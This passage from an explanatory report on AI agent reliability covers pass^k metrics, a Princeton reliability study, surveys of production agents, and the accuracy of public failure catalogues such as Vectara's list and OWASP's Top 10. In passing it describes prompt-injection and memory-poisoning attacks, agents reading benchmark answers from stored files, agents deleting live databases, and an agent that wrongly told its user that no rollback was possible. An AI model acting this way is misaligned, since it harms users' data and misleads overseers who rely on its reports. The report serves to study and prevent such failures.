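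A job can also run on schedule and do nothing. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a feature that should have marked shows as live when they started. The job ran every 60 seconds, but it skipped every show without logging an error because the server had no time-zone data.

Both failures call for an alert when an expected result is missing. One rule could be "alert if no daily analysis has arrived by 8 a.m.", and another "alert if a show is not live ten minutes after its start time". To catch the 13-hour silence, the scaffold would have needed to check that each message from Wu received a reply containing text, not just that the model had answered.

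Alerts must also work when the agent stops working. During the nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter suppressed messages on both alert channels, a monitoring program only wrote a warning to its log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was running. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway through a channel that does not depend on it.

Wu also added a program that compares the list of registered jobs with the Mac's actual schedule. It would have caught the missing daily analysis. But the program could also change the schedule, and a bug in it created duplicate entries three times before Wu made it read-only.

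## Uneven results from run to run, and how production teams cope

An agent can complete a task correctly in one run and fail at it in the next. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the same request can take different routes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, so customers with the same rights would get different answers. Most tests report the average success rate, which does not show whether an agent's results vary on the same task.

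### The chance of succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024) measures how consistently an agent succeeds with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. In this benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, which introduced the measure, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The customer's request and the database stay the same on every attempt, and only the conversation varies.

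If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Developers of coding agents often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. That figure is useful when automated tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but misleading for customer service, where the first attempt is usually the one that counts.

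To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With four successes in five runs, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

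### Two agents with the same average

The 33% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Another agent could average 80% by always solving the same four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the rest.

| Measure | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |

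A company can manage the first agent fairly easily. It can test the agent to find which tasks it fails, give those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. With the second agent, any result could be a failure, so somebody has to check every result. But if a dependable automatic check exists, the second agent is better, because it will almost always succeed within a few attempts, while retrying doesn't help the first agent.

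Real agents solve some tasks more reliably than others. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. On its hardest version, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 22.2% of attempts, and its pass^3, the chance of solving a task three times out of three, was 8.9%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^3 would have been about 1%, and if the agent had always solved the same tasks, it would have been 22.2%.

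Newer models succeed far more often, but their results still vary from run to run. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on multi-step tasks that require exact changes to a product's data, with no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on 28.8% of the tasks. For GPT-5.5, that share was 25.4%.

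### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs reveal only one kind of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on every run? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
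| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased each request in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They turned off random word choice where a model allowed it, but results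 still varied because small rounding differences and the load on a provider's servers can change what a model writes.

Three of the metrics show how the scoring works. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36.

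The Brier score measures whether the agent's confidence was justified. In the team's version, where higher is better, it is 1 minus the average of

(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence gets 0.99 for the task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. An agent that states 50% every time scores 0.75.

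Prompt robustness is the accuracy on rephrased requests divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. For example, "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" might be rephrased with "New York City" and "Friday AM".

The scores below come from the page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* on the Princeton team's public dashboard, and from the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

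| Score on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy improved rapidly. Across both benchmarks, the 15 models on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The team leaves safety out of this average so that many harmless runs cannot hide a rare disaster.

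The two ranges are not directly comparable because a very weak agent can get a high reliability score. An agent that always fails gets the same outcome consistency as one that always succeeds. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with 68.5% to 79.2% accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for prompt robustness means only that rephrasing did not lower its accuracy below 20.5%.

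The τ-bench scores also indicate how many tasks each model solved every time. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published scores for these three models exactly fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. With three runs, a task that a model solved only some of the time scores 1/9 instead of 1, which lowers the average by 0.034. On that basis, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The number of tasks solved in all three runs was at most three for Haiku, 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2, and 18 or 19 for GPT-5.5.

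A customer would surely call GPT-5.5 the more reliable agent, although the number of tasks that agents pass on some runs and fail on others has barely changed. That comparison rests on a difference of two tasks. The conclusion that reliability has lagged is therefore right about the properties the team measured, which it deliberately separated from accuracy, but it does not mean that new agents are only slightly more dependable for users.

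Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy because only perfect accuracy would guarantee reliability. Two agents that still make mistakes can have the same accuracy but need very different supervision, as the two imaginary agents above do. The researchers also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be nearly useless if it returned the same ideas every time.

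Confidence ratings have improved, but not enough to tell people which results to check. GPT-5.2's Brier score was worse than the 0.75 it would have got by stating 50% every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have got by always stating its average success rate of 79.5%. Its ratings were still somewhat informative, since a successful run got a higher rating than a failed one in 72% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. On GAIA, recent models have hardly improved at rating their successes above their failures, and some have got worse.

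Agents were also more consistent from run to run in which actions they chose than in the order they did them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most models coped well with tool faults, but these were mainly visible ones such as timeouts. The experiments with incomplete data in the previous section suggest that agents cope much less well when a tool fails silently.

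The team argues that its metrics could have revealed the weaknesses of Replit's agent and New York City's chatbot before release. This is plausible for the chatbot, because it could give different answers to the same question. But the team matched its metrics to the failures after they happened and did not test either system.

### Errors in the tests and newer results

Some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the tests. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised the predictability scores of almost all the agents.

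The team's February 2026 preprint gave a consistency score of 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the team corrected it. The team also discovered that agents could read the correct answers to GAIA in a stored file or find them on websites, and it blocked the routes it had found.

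These corrections did not change the main conclusion. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the preprint, reported modest gains in reliability for 14 models. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, so a good result on structured customer service does not carry over to open-ended research.

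In late November 2026, the dashboard had no models newer than these, although their makers had released successors. The results also come from one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change them.

### Short runs and human checks in practice

How much this unevenness matters depends on whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. Most companies with working agents seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected survey responses from 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or on trial with users. The three best-known figures from the study come from different groups:

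| Finding | Who answered |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents |
| 70% of teams prompt existing models without further training | 20 interviewed teams |
| 74% of agents depend on people to evaluate their work | 31 survey respondents |

Of the agents, 47% take fewer than five steps. According to the study's abstract, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a model as a judge. Human checks are therefore common, but they may not always be the main method.

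Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a fixed workflow. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot skip or reorder the stages. Fixing the stages removes much of the variation in the order of actions that the Princeton team measured and makes a failure easier to trace to one stage.

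Teams also limit what their agents can do. An agent that investigates software incidents can read the affected systems but can only write a report for an engineer, who decides what to change. Other teams let agents write code in a sandbox, and the code must pass automatic checks before it reaches the live system. Some let the agent reach the live system only through a small set of permitted operations, or give it the same access rights as its user. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous tests.

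Many agents serve a company's own staff first. Employees used 52% of the surveyed systems, outside customers used 40%, and other software used the remaining 8%. The interviewed teams explained that mistakes inside the company do less damage and that experts are nearby to spot them. Even systems for outside customers usually assist an expert who makes the final decision.

Teams prefer prompting over further training partly because a specially trained model needs expensive retraining when its provider releases a new version. But new versions can also break prompts, and one team had to keep older models running beside the new ones because an upgrade would have disrupted its agent. A better model can therefore make an existing agent less reliable until developers have adjusted the prompts and tests.

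People do much of the checking because few automatic checks exist. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in use. Coding agents can run tests within minutes, but a mistake by an AI insurance agent may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. At some teams, a model scores each answer, and an expert reviews the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is essential because the scoring model can miss the same errors as the agent.

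Slow responses are often acceptable, which leaves time for these checks. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams reported that such agents were still ten times as fast as people.

### What the limits cost

Short runs limit damage because a person can correct a mistaken assumption before the agent builds on it, but the frequent reviews also limit how much work the agent can save. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and would take an employee two hours. If the agent stops every ten steps and each review takes ten minutes, the four reviews take 40 minutes, so the agent saves 80 minutes of the employee's time. If each review takes half an hour because the employee has to reconstruct what the agent did, the agent saves no time. Longer runs reduce the number of reviews but make each one harder.

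A fixed workflow covers only the cases its developers expected. An unusual insurance claim may need a document that the workflow has no step for requesting, so an employee has to take over. This may be one reason 80% of respondents use agents to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risks, since speeding up a familiar process is easier to specify and measure.

Restrictions that prevent accidents don't necessarily stop attacks. The interviewed teams prioritized quality over security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access for protection. But 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data, and read-only access does not stop a planted instruction from making an agent leak it.

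The trade is probably worthwhile for many current uses, especially where mistakes are serious and review is quick, but it is a poor one for work that is easy to undo.

### Survivor bias and longer runs in 2026

The survey cannot show that these limits made the agents succeed. It describes systems that reached users and includes little about those that companies abandoned. If the abandoned agents also ran for fewer than ten steps, short runs would not explain why the others succeeded. *Measuring Agents in Production* did not compare how well simple and complex agents worked, although a summary of its 2026 conference version includes the claim that "the best agents are deliberately simple".

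Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes take substantially more steps than deployed agents. They interpret this as teams cutting back autonomy before release, and their interviews support that. But simple tasks may also be more likely to reach production. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and companies willing to talk, mostly in the Americas. A stronger test would give the same agent the same work under different step limits and compare the errors, the finished tasks and the time people spent reviewing.

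The data end in November 2025, so a new survey would be needed to show whether ordinary companies now allow their agents more than ten steps. Some agents did run for much longer in 2026. Wu's personal assistant worked unattended for weeks, and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café. But the first was a researcher's private system and the second was a company's deliberate experiment, and both went wrong in ways that closer supervision could have limited. The main reason for keeping runs short also remained in July 2026, when the best model in E-Bench still failed at least once in three attempts on 41% of the tasks.

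## Shared lists of agent failures: what they contain and how accurate they are

Developers rarely see traces from other people's agents. Replit, Amazon and GetOnStack published none, so most people know about their agents' failures from news reports or from public catalogues that condense each one to a sentence or two. Errors in a catalogue spread easily because people who repeat an entry may never open the court ruling or news report behind it.

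### Vectara's list and its rules

*Awesome AI Agent Failures*, the list that defines the seven failure modes, is one of the "awesome lists" on GitHub, collections of links on one topic that volunteers help maintain. It is in the GitHub account of Vectara, which sells its hallucination checker and software that answers questions from a company's own documents. In December 2025 Vectara also announced a product that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, according to BriefGlance's *Vectara Tackles AI's 95% Failure Rate with New Guardian Agent* (2025).

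A January 2026 copy of the list contains the table of failure modes, 12 case studies, and 22 papers, tools, books, events and other lists. At least three of those 22 are Vectara's own material on hallucination. The company benefits when developers worry about the problems its products address, so there is good reason to compare the tools on the list with others. That interest doesn't affect whether reported events, such as Air Canada losing its case, happened.

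An October 2026 index counts 78 resources in Vectara's *awesome-agent-failures*, including papers, books, conferences and a link for giving the project a star. Counted the same way, the January copy had about 40, so the list roughly doubled in nine months. By October its maintainers had also sorted the cases into groups such as "Legal and Financial Incidents" and "Autonomous Agent Failures".

Anyone can propose an addition, and the maintainers review it. Under the rules in *Contributing to Awesome AI Agent Failures*, a new case must describe what the agent was supposed to do, what it did and what harm followed, and must link to public documentation. Contributors should include steps for reproducing the failure when they can, but they don't have to supply a trace.

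The requirement for a public source keeps out rumours, but it also favours failures that led to a lawsuit or a viral post over ordinary ones that a team fixed quietly. Links must also work without a subscription or login, so when the original report is behind a paywall, contributors have to cite a free article that retells it. This can make entries less accurate, because a retelling can drop a qualification or treat two events as one.

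Each failure mode has its own page with a section on detection and mitigation. Anyone who proposes a fix there must explain why it works and link to a public repository with working code. They need to give figures on its effectiveness only "if available", so developers may try the code without knowing whether it has prevented any failures.

The requirement for code also makes it hard to list sensible fixes that are not programs a contributor could link to, such as Replit's separation of its development and production databases, or the mandatory peer review Amazon introduced after the Kiro interruption. For commercial tools, the guide's rules require a page with a pricing heading but no evidence that the tool works, beyond the general standards for links and relevance.

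### Few of the first 12 cases involved agents

Only two of the 12 cases in the January copy clearly involved a model that acted through tools.

| What the system did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Acted through tools | Replit's deleted database; Antigravity's wiped drive |
| Entered orders | McDonald's drive-through |
| Talked with people | Air Canada; the Chevrolet dealership; New York City; DPD; Character.AI |
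| Wrote a false news item | Grok's story about a basketball player |
| Wrote text that people then used | Lawyers' invented court cases; Vanderbilt University's condolence email; Sports Illustrated's fake authors |

McDonald's voice-ordering system is a borderline case. It reportedly ordered 260 chicken nuggets and added bacon to ice cream, so it did more than talk. But turning speech into an order doesn't require a model that chooses among tools and reads the results.

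The distinction matters when choosing safeguards, because a read-only database account would have protected Lemkin's data but would not stop a lawyer from filing six invented cases. The chatbot cases are still relevant, because agents also write answers to customers. The three cases in the last row mainly involve people who failed to check a text before using it, and by October the list had more cases like these. In one, two expert reports contained invented citations, and a court later dismissed the plaintiff's claims.

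The list also mixes real incidents with made-up examples. In the table of failure modes, only the $1 car comes from an identifiable incident. The Paris itinerary and Sarah's calendar are obviously illustrations, but the email agent that "permanently" removed 10,000 customer inquiries is easy to mistake for a real incident. That example includes no company or date and is probably invented, so it isn't good evidence that agents delete customers' email.

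### Errors in the short descriptions

Several entries about real incidents are inaccurate in ways that better records can correct.

| Incident | Claim in the list | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | $812 in damages | $650.88 in damages; interest and fees brought the total to $812.02 |
| Chevrolet dealership | A legally binding $1 deal | The chatbot called the offer binding, but it was not |
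| Replit | The agent tried to hide its actions | The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly ruled out a rollback; Lemkin's complaints about a cover-up concerned earlier bugs |
| Amazon Q extension | Only a syntax error prevented mass destruction across more than a million installations | About 964,000 installations since the extension first appeared, not copies of the altered version |

All four errors make the incident more dramatic. The entry on the $47,000 loop presents the 264 hours and the agents' roles as facts, although the story comes from one company's account. The Antigravity entry fits the evidence well, including its description of Turbo mode's role.

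None of these mistakes changes the basic lesson of a case. A developer who reads the Air Canada entry will still learn that a company can be liable for its chatbot's answers. The Replit error is more serious because it suggests that the agent was deceptive, when the better-supported problem is that it had access to live data. A developer who believes the entry might work on detecting lies before restricting the agent's database access.

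### The Amazon retail outages

The list's least accurate entry is about Amazon's shopping site. According to the October index, Amazon Q gave engineers advice from an outdated wiki, and this caused four high-severity incidents in one week, 6.3 million lost orders and a six-hour outage. Nearly every detail has a source, but the sources describe different events.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* first reported the story in March 2026. A briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a months-long trend of incidents, without specifying which incidents. Amazon attributed the nearly six-hour outage to an erroneous software deployment. The article does not mention a wiki or give a figure for lost orders.

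Amazon defended itself in a statement that Quinn dates to March 11. It wrote that one engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool, which it did not name, had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It described the recent outages as "separate, unrelated operational issues" and denied that AI-written code had played a part in any of them.

The count of four appears in Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, who attributes it to the Financial Times. The lost orders come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The broadcaster NDTV relays the documents' account of two incidents, and Roytburg adds what customers experienced in the second:

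| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong for customers | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No access to checkout, prices or account details |
| Lost orders | About 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Cause in the documents | Amazon Q, in part | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process |

The list therefore attributes the losses of March 5 to Q, although the documents connect Q with March 2. This mistake overstates by about fiftyfold the number of orders lost with Q's involvement. Amazon has not said that the wiki incident was the one on March 2, but it probably was, since the company acknowledges AI involvement in only one incident. The list also puts the case under "Autonomous Agent Failures", even though an engineer read the advice and decided to follow it.

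There is also some reason to doubt Amazon's version. Its internal review called Q "one of the primary contributors" to the March 2 incident, according to *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a repost of Business Insider's summary. Amazon publicly maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI. Roytburg reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing document before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. Quinn found the public defence unconvincing because a tool that gives bad advice based on old documentation still contributes to the failure.

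The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about the remedy. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, while Amazon denied adding any approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. The documents that NDTV relays describe a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review each change. That requirement would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applies to every change, with or without AI.

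A more accurate entry would need only three sentences:

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. Business Insider reported that internal documents listed Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors. Amazon acknowledges one incident, probably this one, in which an engineer followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice, but denies that AI was the cause.

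A second catalogue contains different errors about the same week. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes outages in both the online store and AWS to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon denies both points. The Financial Times mentioned AWS only when recalling separate incidents, such as Kiro's deletion in December, so the software that wrote the summary may have merged them with the retail outages.

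Both entries list AI as the cause of major outages at Amazon, but they aren't independent evidence, since both derive from the same few news reports. Anyone counting incidents across catalogues would have to trace each entry to its origin to avoid counting one event twice.

### Catalogues with other rules

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors decide what to publish. It groups articles about the same event under one number so that readers can compare accounts. Incident 1152 covers the Replit deletion, and Incident 1178 links to Gupta's bug report about Gemini CLI and its session log. The database is therefore more useful for checking what happened than a list that gives each failure one line. But it records harm rather than fixes, so a developer has to work out the fix from the reports.

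Some smaller collections focus more on how to fix failures. Each entry in *Agent Failure Gallery* has an excerpt from a trace, a diagnosis and a fix. Anyone can submit an entry through GitHub, and the entries are anonymous. One describes a chat service that kept generating a reply after the user had closed the tab. With 10,000 users a day abandoning slow replies, this wasted $1,200 a month.

That figure is at least plausible. It works out to 0.4 cents per abandoned reply, enough for about 270 tokens at $15 per million output tokens. Newspapers would never report a failure this small, but many teams could have it. A catalogue that required a public source would have to reject most such cases. Anonymity makes it easier for companies to share them, but outsiders can't confirm them.

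AWS's *sample-why-agents-fail* focuses more on fixes. It is a repository of runnable code examples for preventing hallucinations, timeouts and memory loss, built with AWS's own tools for building agents. The repository is organised as a course in techniques and does not document particular incidents.

| Collection | Who adds material | Evidence | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Awesome AI Agent Failures* | Anyone, subject to the maintainers' review | A public source | Yes, with working code |
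| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors' review | Published reports | Not its purpose |
| OECD monitor | Software that classifies news | News reports | Not its purpose |
| *Agent Failure Gallery* | Anyone, through GitHub | An anonymous trace excerpt | Yes, in every entry |
| AWS repository | AWS | Research and sample code | Yes, as working code |

Developers would do best to use these lists together, because the collections with the most checkable incidents contain the least guidance on fixes, and the gallery with the most practical detail is the hardest to check. For example, a developer who finds an incident on Vectara's list could look it up in the AI Incident Database.

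### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025), the software-security organisation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025. The list describes risks and gives advice on reducing them, while OWASP records incidents in a separate tracker. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and a board with members from bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed it.

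In a post introducing the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attach a named example to six of the ten risks:

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions make an assistant leak data | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent exceed its intended role | |
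| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Attackers poison components that an agent loads as it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input leads an agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text changes an agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | |
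| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | |
| Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | |
| Rogue agents | An agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", but their post doesn't show this for the four risks it gives no example of. Some of these are easy to illustrate. For instance, Long's forged board documents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom show how false messages can misdirect two agents at once.

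Two of the six examples are also questionable. The post cites Amazon Q as a case of agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs", but the instructions planted in the extension never ran. The case fits better under supply chain vulnerabilities, and it would also belong there in Microsoft's taxonomy. The post lists Replit's agent as a rogue agent, a category that includes concealment, and so repeats the weakest part of Vectara's entry.

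OWASP's list has far more expert reviewers than Vectara's, but it too has contributors with something to sell. The reviewers included two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team and the technology chief of Zenity, the security company that reconstructed the Amazon Q timeline. Most such experts work for companies that sell AI or products to protect it. The announcement also includes endorsements from security companies, and one of them, HUMAN, uses its endorsement to promote its own product.

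Contributors to these lists have overlapping roles, so agreement between lists may not be independent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft's work on agent failures refers to OWASP's earlier catalogue of threats. If Microsoft and OWASP both include memory poisoning, that suggests experts share a view of the threat, but it does not provide two independent measurements of how often it happens.

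OWASP's list is a reasonable starting point for a security review, because its risks apply to many kinds of agent and come with countermeasures. But it leaves out most failures that happen without an attacker or a breach of permissions. Claudius's discounts and the model that multiplied revenue by prices don't clearly fit any of its ten risks, so a team that checked only for those risks could still release an agent that gives wrong answers.

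### One failure as a useful entry

*Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, the programme of a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets a higher standard for describing failures. It calls for definitions with clear boundaries, minimal triggers that others can reproduce, diagnosis from the trace, and fixes that others can verify. It also invites strong negative results, such as good evidence that a popular fix fails, which none of the catalogues above specifically requests.

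A case from *Agent Failure Gallery* shows how an entry could meet most of this standard. A scheduling agent booked meetings eight hours off because its instructions stated that all times were in Pacific Standard Time and its booking tool had no separate time zone setting. The dates, tool call and reply below are invented to complete the example.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The standing instructions state that all times are Pacific. A user asks for a meeting with Sarah at 2 p.m. on January 13, 2026. The booking tool accepts a time without a zone. |
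| Trace | The model calls the tool with the start time 2026-01-13T14:00:00. The tool returns a confirmation for 14:00 UTC, the world's reference time. The model tells the user that the meeting is at 2 p.m. |
| Cause | The calendar service treats a time without a zone as UTC, so it books 6 a.m. Pacific time. The instruction about the time zone reached the model but not the service. |
| Fix | The tool requires a local time and a named zone, such as America/Los_Angeles, and rejects calls that lack either. The scaffold reads the booking back and puts the actual local time in the message to the user. |
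| Test | The calendar must store 2 p.m. on January 13 as 22:00 UTC and 2 p.m. on July 14 as 21:00 UTC. The tool must reject a call without a zone. |

In the list of seven failure modes, this could count as incorrect tool use, because the model gave a time without a time zone, or as a verification failure, because it overlooked "UTC" in the confirmation. A developer can't work out what to change from either label, but can from the trace, which shows that the zone was missing and how the service interpreted the time.

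To confirm the cause, a developer can send the tool the same call with only the Pacific zone added. If the calendar then stores the right hour, the missing zone was responsible. If it doesn't, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

The test includes a July date because California's clocks move forward in spring. A fix that always added eight hours would pass a test in January but book every summer meeting an hour late. A named zone lets the software apply the right difference for each date.

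The entry should mention that the fix, a rule about formats, can't resolve an ambiguous time zone. If Sarah works in New York, "2 p.m." could mean her time or the user's, so the agent has to ask which one the user meant.

The calendar and tool checks involve only ordinary code, so one run per version is enough. The model's choice of zone can vary between runs, so it needs repeated trials. If the model chose wrongly 10% of the time, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so 30 clean runs would be fairly good evidence of an error rate below 10%. The entry should give the number of trials and the model's version, because a later model may behave differently.

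The developer should also confirm that the test fails on the old tool, much as Wu now tries every new check on a deliberate fault.

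## Whether shared lists help people build better agents

Writing an entry as thorough as the time-zone example takes work, which is worthwhile only if the entry helps other developers build better agents. A shared list could give each failure a common name, make it easier to recognise, supply tests that anyone can run, and pass on lessons that would otherwise stay inside one company. The evidence that these things help is strongest for tests and weakest for names alone. Nearly all of it comes from experiments in which software, rather than a developer, used the categories.

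### Many names for one failure

Shared names for failures would let developers search for other people's experience of the same problem, but new lists tend to use their own names. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define ten failure modes for AgentScope, a program that diagnoses failed runs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents nine categories for a similar program, AgentRx, although the company's Red Team already had its own taxonomy. The matches below are approximate.

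| What happens | *Awesome AI Agent Failures* | MAST | AgentScope | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call lacks a required input | Incorrect tool use | No close match | Invocation issue | Invalid invocation |
| The agent repeats finished steps | Verification and termination failure | Step repetition | Step loop | Plan adherence failure |
| The agent stops too early | Verification and termination failure | Premature termination | Premature termination | Plan adherence failure |
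| The agent reaches one conclusion and acts on another | No close match | Reasoning-action mismatch | Action mismatch | Plan adherence failure |

A developer who searched for "premature termination" would find the right category in two of these lists and miss it in the other two. The lists also divide failures differently, with one AgentRx category covering three problems that MAST separates. Albayaydh and colleagues grouped the failures in the papers they reviewed into six clusters, such as tool-call errors and planning failures. These clusters allow rough comparison, but they are too broad for a developer to learn from them what to repair.

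### 1,593 failures from papers and GitHub

The failures on a list depend heavily on where its compilers look. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen compare 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from public bug reports and code changes on GitHub.

They searched GitHub for material up to August 2025, combining phrases about agents with words such as "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash". Of 5,313 distinct reports and code changes, 467 contained a usable failure, and many contained several. The failures came from 229 repositories, none of which supplied more than 8.9% of them.

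Each failure is labeled with one of 65 types, the stage of work, the ability involved, and who or what was responsible. For example, when a tool call fails, the agent is responsible if it made up an input, but the service is responsible if the request was valid and the service was down. If the service returned a garbled reply and the agent used it without checking, both contributed.

To test the labels, a second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the four kinds of label. In early trials, before the researchers clarified their rules, it was about 0.3 to 0.4. Developers who read a category's name without studying its rules would probably agree less than the trained labellers did.

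| Failure type | Share of failures from papers | Share of failures from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or API fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input has the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent runs unsafe code | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning fails | 8.1% | 0.7% |

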